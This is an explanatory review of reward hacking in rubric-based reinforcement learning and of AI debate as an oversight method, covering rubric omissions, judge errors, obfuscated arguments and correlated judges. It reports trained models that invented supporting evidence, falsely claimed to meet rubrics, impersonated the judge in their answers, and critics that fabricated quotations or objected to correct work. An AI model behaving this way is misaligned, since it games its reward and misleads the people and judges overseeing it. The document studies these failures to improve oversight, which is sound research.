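
### Missing criteria and mistaken judges

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues attributed reward hacking to what rubrics leave out, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria for avoiding faults or getting facts right. An expert writing a rubric can list the facts an answer needs but can't list every way it could mislead.

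One study trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a strong judge. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then compared its medical answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

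Mahmoud and colleagues also found that judges give credit by mistake. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical training judge, the three-model panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in training and 65% later. A typical mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger training judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21%, and overall quality still declined, but by roughly half as much.

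Each explanation implies a different remedy. If judges' mistakes are the cause, a better judge should be enough. If rubrics leave out important requirements, adding them should help even when the reward remains a sum. If summing the criteria is the problem, combining the same criteria differently should help.

The September experiment tested the last two predictions. The added criterion required the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the ordinary sum, while grouping the original criteria raised it by 8.9. The results support both explanations, but combining the two remedies recovered only 17.1 of the 28.1 lost points. The added criterion had an advantage because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

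*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) provides evidence that training can exploit a rubric's weighting as well as its omissions. During training on chat questions, the total rubric score rose while scores on conciseness criteria fell. The rubrics asked for conciseness but gave it too little weight to offset the gains elsewhere. The researchers then standardised the scores for each broad quality, such as communication style, and gave each quality equal weight. Late in training, this raised results by 5.1 points on a chat benchmark but only 1.9 on HealthBench, where the training rubrics were already more balanced.

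The September study's results on science questions were the opposite. Training lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points on a separate scale. Grouping the criteria in their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting them with failure clauses recovered 7.5. Combining criteria differently seems to help most when a model can satisfy them just by mentioning things, and less when they require a derivation.

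Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, changed both the requirements and the sum. Their judge checks whether each sentence of an answer is factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. If P is the share of sentences that pass and C is the coverage, the reward is

$$r=\frac{(1+b^2)\,P\,C}{b^2P+C}$$

where b sets how much coverage matters. At b = 1, an answer with a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.2 earns 0.33, while one with 0.7 for both earns 0.70. Ordinary rubric training produced medical answers that beat the untrained model's in only 10.6% of comparisons, and the new reward raised this to 68.0%. On HealthBench the rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. These are the best results for any of these remedies, though a model again did the judging, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new requirement from that of the new formula.

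### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives the model a fixed target, and a shortcut that works once will work at every later step. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step:

$$\tilde r=\frac{\sum_j m_jw_jc_j}{\sum_j m_jw_j}$$

This is the ordinary rubric reward with one addition, m_j, which is 1 if criterion j stays in for that step and 0 if it is dropped. All answers to a question are scored with the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them.

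Dropping half the criteria (dropout) raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on difficult medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions. Peak scores changed little. On science, scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. In medicine, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 31.2, better than dropout's late average, but finding the peak requires regular checks by a stronger judge.

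Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If two criteria have the same meaning and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping similar criteria together.

Randomly dropping criteria can't supply a missing one, such as a criterion that forbids burying the key advice. Some researchers therefore add criteria as problems appear. *AMARIS* (2026) has a model review training records, correct rubric wording that the policy has exploited, and add penalties, with a stronger one if the same exploit returns. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs rubrics before training. Both approaches require someone to recognise the behaviour as a fault.

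### Wrong answers that convince people

Human graders can also reward the wrong thing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgments. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and the researchers compared their verdicts with known answers.

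Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. When the models answered questions about stories, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training with one of the reward models, up from 41.0% before. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the simple tests people usually tried.

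In December 2025, an attempted replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on these results. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The original study's first author told them that this was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full story either.

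When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the full stories but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the human judgments. They still accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, but the original figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

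The flaw in the original experiment could easily occur in professional grading. A litigator who reads a memo without the case file can only reward it for sounding convincing. Giving graders the file and enough time to check the memo against it would reduce the incentive to bluff.

### When a decline looks like a difference of opinion

In mathematics, a persuasive wrong answer still fails the check. Litigators, however, disagree about the quality of a model's legal memos even before training. If training then makes the memos longer and more one-sided, some litigators may dislike them and others may defend the approach, so a developer could easily mistake a real decline for another difference of opinion.

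Model judges disagreed in this way about the science answers in the September study. Two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 1.2% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it 90.3% of the time. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have weighed those qualities differently. Yet even among the answers that DeepSeek preferred, at most 1% of the trained model's avoided repetition and unhelpful material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's.

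Completeness is a poor guide to quality even where experts agree. When physicians wrote answers for *ClinConsensus*, they met only 34% of the criteria that other physicians had prepared for the same cases. A model that meets far more of the criteria may be giving better advice, or it may be including details a doctor would sensibly leave out.

Remedies for reward hacking can also make a one-sided rubric worse. Suppose the litigators' rubric groups "identifies the legal point that courts have not settled" with "recommends settling", and groups the two criteria about money separately. Memo A (settle) then earns 0.67 and Memo B (trial) earns 0.33, compared with 0.80 and 0.67 under the ordinary sum. Memo B loses its credit for identifying the unsettled law because it recommends trial.

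The September study's instructions for rewriting groups go further by requiring the model to state the correct position when criteria contradict each other, "not just note that people disagree". This makes sense when one criterion is wrong, but when experts really disagree, it removes their dispute from the reward. Ryu and colleagues' method could have a similar effect, because it treats a paragraph explaining the minority's view as unnecessary if no criterion requires it.

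### Checks that still work

Before training, developers can test a reward by editing answers, as the September study did. For the lawsuit, they could delete the filing deadline from a good memo, add a list of irrelevant cases, and see whether the score rises. The test works on a contested question as long as both camps agree that the edit makes the memo worse.

During training, developers can track criteria that the reward leaves out. On disputed questions, these should be criteria that both camps accept, such as whether a memo states the facts correctly and gives the best reason for the alternative. Tracking needs to start early. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a model bonus points for irrelevant features, such as praising its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of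 eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers. Citing many authorities might be such a feature in legal memos.

A judge from another model family can reveal mistakes that the training judge keeps rewarding. Yang and colleagues point out that if the second judge were merely stricter, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while the training judge's rose. The family matters, since in the September study a model related to the training judge measured a loss of only 8.2 points in appropriateness, while DeepSeek measured a loss of 28.1. But even a judge from another family will miss whatever the rubric leaves out if it uses the same rubric.

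Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

Here C is the rubric, and the average is per token (a word or part of a word). Δ moves towards zero as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In four training runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three-model panel's score, so it could show when to stop training. But Δ depends on the rubric, so it can't detect criteria that the rubric is missing.

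Some tricks are easy to catch by regrading answers with different instructions. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model learned to claim that its answers met the rubric without supplying the content it called for. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the answers they had flagged, this time ignoring such claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

Comparing the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric can reveal problems that nobody listed in advance. The comparison should be blind, and model judges should see each pair in both orders. In the September study, both judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers, DeepSeek in about 66% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in about 94%.

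On a contested question, the developer should run this comparison with experts and record which side each one favours. If training has only moved the model towards settling, the three litigators who favour settling should like its memos more and the other two should like them less. If both groups prefer the untrained model's memos, the quality has probably fallen.

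## Debate where a correct answer exists

A judge who reviews a model's memo without help may miss mistakes, and training gradually teaches the model which ones the judge misses. *Debate* rewards a second model for pointing out the memo's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Researchers have mostly tested it on questions with known answers, where they can check whether the judge reached the right verdict.

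### From a verdict to two rewards

The original version has four steps:

1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each model does best by maximizing its chance of winning.

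The debaters are usually copies of one model, so that model learns both to answer questions and to argue against answers. After training, the developer can ask it for an answer without running a debate. The judge can be a person or a model that predicts people's verdicts.

In a common variant, one model (the solver) writes an answer, another (the critic) argues against it, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, collected eight votes from their judge on each answer. If six votes accept the answer, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.)

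Both versions assume that, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model does best by giving the correct answer, because a false one would draw an objection the model can't answer. In the original version, both sides may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In the variant with a critic, the critic gains nothing by agreeing that an answer is correct, so it may have to argue against a correct answer.

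Suppose a supplier sues a company in June 2025, claiming that it broke a contract in March 2019. The law allows six years to sue. The solver writes a 40-page memo concluding that the claim is too late. The critic objects that the two companies signed an agreement that paused this time limit for six months. The solver replies that the agreement covers a different contract, and the critic points out that the agreement's second clause names both contracts. The judge can settle the matter by reading that clause.

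This only works if the judge sees the real agreement, since two models could argue indefinitely about a document that neither can produce. The rules also have to keep the debate on one point. If the solver drops the deadline and argues instead that the contract was void, it should lose, because it never answered the objection.

One flaw defeats an argument if every step is necessary. Many medical and legal conclusions instead rest on several pieces of weak evidence, and losing one may hardly matter. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it.

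### What a limited judge could check

Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 or 0. H is fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

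A judge working alone can answer only questions that such an algorithm can solve. If a model supplies a solution, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, the class known as NP. An opponent extends this further. In a debate with one statement from each side, the first model wins if

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

This means that some statement x survives every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another layer of the same condition. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

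Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting prime numbers. Suppose the solver states how many primes there are below a million, and how many fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of those counts must be wrong. The critic picks a half with a wrong count, the solver splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge has done about 20 additions and tested one number, instead of testing a million.

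The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy, since no real model could play perfectly on every problem in PSPACE. The assumption of unlimited computing power has caused the most trouble because it means the critic always knows which half is wrong.

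### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) on debates between people, many about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

In their simplest example, the debate is about whether a particular 617-digit number has any factors other than itself and 1. A quick test shows that it does, without revealing what they are. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which, they would have to find out where the factors are, which is far harder than running the test.

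A dishonest debater can also use this trick in ordinary language. They pick a related claim that would be true if their answer were right but has only an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assert it as support for their answer, then do the same with more claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in 1,000. The opponent can therefore be almost certain that the argument contains a mistake without being able to point to it.

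A wrong legal memo might contain one faulty step among 100 plausible ones, so checking one step at random would find the fault 1% of the time. A correct memo of the same length looks much the same to the judge, because a dishonest critic can claim it has a mistake somewhere, just as an honest critic would of the wrong memo. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small enough to search or still holds when a few of its steps are wrong.

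They add that experts can be justifiably confident of far more than they can prove to a layperson step by step. A radiologist may recognise a clot from long experience, but an argument in which a non-doctor could check every step might be very long, and the radiologist might not be able to find a mistake in it.

### Bets on each part of an argument

One response is to require debaters to write out their complete argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols of this kind in which the honest side can win with limited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument may be too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own calculation is short.

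*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short by changing the opponent's role. One model, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, assigns each one a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and indicates whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. In the next round, the prover splits that claim, and the estimator assigns probabilities to its parts.

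Apart from a factor that depends on the round, the prover's reward is

$$a\,(v-p)$$

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and a is +1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, v is a human verdict of 1 for true or 0 for false. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws v at random using the estimator's new probabilities. The estimator's reward is the same number with the opposite sign. The prover also gets an opening reward that depends on how likely the estimator thinks its overall answer is.

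Suppose a prover splits a false conclusion into 100 claims, one of them false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and calls the estimate too low, it gains 0.01 when the claim is true and loses 0.99 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99, or zero. Hiding the flaw no longer helps, because the prover can gain on average only if its estimates are more accurate than the estimator's.

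An honest prover needs two conditions to be sure of winning. First, it must be able to answer correctly every smaller question that its argument raises. Second, the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not overturn the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\;\le\;\rho\,\varepsilon$$

where a small ρ means a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of asking whether most studies of a drug found that it works. If two-thirds did, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random quarter are wrong, each positive study has a 25% chance of being one of them, and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 100. The argument about the supplier's deadline has only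 a few steps, so it is fairly stable.

A true conclusion will lose the debate if every argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error, because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. Their guarantee against dishonest provers holds without either condition.

The guarantees can be very weak in practice. An honest prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, that is 1/4,096, and the estimator's error has to be small compared with that. The proof's upper bound on the computing power needed also grows more than eightfold with each claim added to a split. A trained model might need much less, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the definition of stability used in the first version of the main theorem.

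Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. They attribute these failures to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. But both models had only about a billion parameters, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about stronger models.

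Theoretical results also give reason to doubt that training will find the honest strategy. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn from verdicts alone what the judge accepts. They prove that opposing debaters can never learn the right answers in some cases where cooperating debaters would make only a few mistakes. Judging errors can also multiply a learner's mistakes. For some problems, a learner that would make d mistakes with a perfect judge makes a number proportional to d × k if the judge errs k times.

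### Experiments with hidden text

Irving and colleagues' first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any, a protection that judges of written arguments often lack.

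Later experiments used short stories. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael describes judges who chose between two answers to a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they had not read. The debaters had read it and could show the judges verified quotations. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser, who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

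Debate beat consultancy in several of these experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the story too, so part of the debaters' help came from finding evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning. Finding evidence is still useful to a senior lawyer with no time to read a large case file. Consultancy can also be too easy to beat, because the adviser must defend answers it would never have chosen.

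Most of these studies tested debate without training the debaters. An Anthropic project trained debaters in 2023 but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported raising the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points. Its debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on debate makes a model's own answers more accurate.

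### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer Google models have since replaced, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, except in a comparison run with verifiable rewards, where it also determined the reward.

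Accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3% with verifiable rewards, 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and verifiable rewards. Debate's two-point gain over the judge alone is uncertain because it comes from three training runs without a critic and four with one. The statistical analysis also treated repeated answers to the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes it overconfident.

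The larger difference appeared after the peak. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to add comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge remained much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so in law or medicine this stability would matter more than two extra points.

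Some of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones, which kept the contest balanced. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. But a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error, which could be a serious handicap in a complex medical case.

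Asking the critic to be honest made no difference. One set of instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy then held up best when the solver could reply to the critic, less well when it could not, and worst with no critic. When the solver could reply, accuracy with the weakened judge was almost the same as with the normal judge and no reply. The debates were poor, though. The critic often invented quotations when the solver could not reply, and used capital letters and accusations when the solver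 could.

In another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, a critic made the gaming worse. Kenton and colleagues report that this study also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the solver could already do most of its problems before training, and that Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, but nobody has isolated which difference mattered.

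The solver's accuracy can rise even while the critic is persuading the judge to reject correct solutions, because training usually compares a solver's answers with one another. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions receive four times as much reward on average. The solver stops learning when the critic wins whether or not the solution is correct.

### How good the critic and judge must be

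Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic improves a weak judge's verdicts, without training either of them. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, so it was more like a second reviewer than an opponent. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics to the original tests on code and logic puzzles. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 in deciding whether solutions were correct.

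| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solver also defends it | Critic added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
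| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes in the eight rows because they compare debate with a solver defending its own answer. That defence often misled the judge in mathematics, which makes debate look better by comparison. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, adding a critic clearly helped in four rows and made things worse in the last one.

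In their original tests, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in three of the five pairings and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from the data which matters more. When debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct ones as before.

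Even a successful judge may just be following the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder problems probably explain some of that drop. But a critic that learned in training to object to everything would be dangerous if the judge accepted its conclusions without checking them.

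Letting the two sides reply to each other barely helped in these tests, but it did help the weakened judge in Google DeepMind's experiment. Training may explain the difference, because a solver has more to rebut once its critic has learned to raise false objections.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried to predict the effects of training without training a model. It had a model write many solutions and kept the ones the judge scored highest, which imitates the pressure of a reward. On ten programming problems, stronger selection made the chosen solutions less accurate when the judge worked alone, but not when a critic was added. Using the most damaging of several critiques instead of an ordinary one had no clear effect. The full experiment used only 28 questions on programming, logic and formal proofs, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

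Kenton and colleagues concluded otherwise after preliminary runs in which a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Training can teach a model new ways to fool a fixed critic, as it does with a fixed rubric, whereas selection can only choose among answers the model already writes.

### Without an answer key

All these experiments, from the handwritten digits to competition mathematics, used questions whose answers the researchers knew. Google DeepMind's debaters trained without the answer key, but the researchers needed it to discover that debate had worked. The judge's scores rose with and without a critic, and the researchers could tell only from the key that accuracy was falling in one of the two cases. A developer training a model to write legal memos would see the scores rise but would have no answer key to check them against.

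The answer key also helped the researchers check the rules of the debate. People can notice without it that a critic wins nearly every time, but they need known answers to find out whether a 150-word limit makes the solver less accurate. The judge's task was also easier, because Kenton and colleagues told it to consider only whether the final number was right. A memo about the supplier's deadline has a comparable final answer, because a court can rule that the claim was late or in time, but advice about whether to settle the case does not have one.

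## Debate where judges or experts are divided

When researchers know the right answer to a question, they can measure how often a debate moves judges from a false belief to a true one. They can't do this when experts disagree about the answer, as the five litigators do about settling. Debate has helped people judge established facts more accurately, but on contested questions a win may show only that the judge already agreed with the winning side.

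### Changing people's minds about settled facts

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on technologies few of them knew much about. One topic was supersonic airliners. Someone who believes these never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half the participants held the true general belief about their topic, and the rest a false one.

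Some participants chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others heard from a single adviser instead, as in consultancy.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Several people, debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
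| Several people, debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point gain from debate is statistically significant but probably overstates the benefit. The debate readers happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing again would have improved their score. Their final accuracy was nine points higher than that of people with a single adviser. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, so that difference has a margin of error of about 15 points. Better support comes from 127 people who read a debate before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain was not significant after correcting for multiple tests.

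The researchers calculated the votes afterwards from individual answers. If there were 72 groups, as the figures suggest, weighting votes by confidence produced only two more correct verdicts than a plain majority. However, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debate. Even with weighted voting, about one verdict in three was wrong, so a developer using these verdicts as rewards would often reward the wrong side.

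Debate can also help people with strong opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, and the judges could question them.

Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. With a single adviser, who was wrong half the time by design, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% in the mainstream group but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was therefore small among sceptics and could be due to chance.

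An opponent mainly protected judges from bad advice. When a judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge gave in about half the time. Debate also made people's stated confidence more accurate, with a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.231, compared with 0.335 for consultancy, where there is only one adviser. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than people scored after debate and better than they scored after consultancy.

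### Model judges

Rahman and colleagues also tried model judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues tested more models and found that debate made no significant difference in most settings. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

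The researchers then instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate. With a true belief, it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, so reading both sides strengthened whichever belief the model started with. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after starting with a false belief.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, which left little room for improvement. The induced beliefs are a poor substitute for real ones, because a model told to think like a sceptic may keep doing so regardless of the evidence. These results are a reason to test a model judge before training with it, but they don't show how a model would respond if it had learned a false belief in ordinary training.

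### When judges share a mistake

As with any majority vote, adding judges helps little when they share a misconception. Training a debater to win can also reward it for finding that misconception and building its arguments around it.

Dishonest debaters can often exploit judges' false intuitions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) classified the reasons for judges' errors in debates about stories. The dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition in 29% of the mistaken verdicts, while rhetoric and style had swayed the judge in 8%. But in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories and found that tricks such as padding and jargon moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

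In a 2026 paper, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call exploiting judges' errors *judge hacking*. As Carro and colleagues explain, the paper gives theoretical arguments that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

A hypothetical example shows why diversity matters. Suppose a dishonest debater can choose among 20 arguments, each with a 10% chance of fooling any given judge, and knows the judges well enough to pick an argument that works if one exists. The table shows the chance that at least one argument fools a majority of the judges.

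| Judges | Unrelated weaknesses | Identical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 | 43% | 88% |
| 7 | 5% | 88% |

Seven judges give good protection if their weaknesses differ, but none if they all share the same ones. Three judges with different weaknesses still fail 43% of the time, although a randomly chosen argument would fool a majority of them only 2.8% of the time. A jury tested on ordinary arguments can therefore look much safer than it would be against a trained debater.

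Copies of one model are closer to the right-hand column. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the error in a panel's average verdict as

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big]$$

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0, five judges reduce the variance to a fifth. At ρ = 0.95, they reduce it by only 4%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels made of copies of small Qwen3 models. With the smallest of them, going from one judge to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing models from different companies did not by itself make the errors independent.

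In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion among judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven varied judges, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Judges in the minority on the varied panels gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8% of the time versus 11.1%), while those on the identical panels gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% versus 8.6%). The varied judges had different invented backgrounds as well as different underlying models, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

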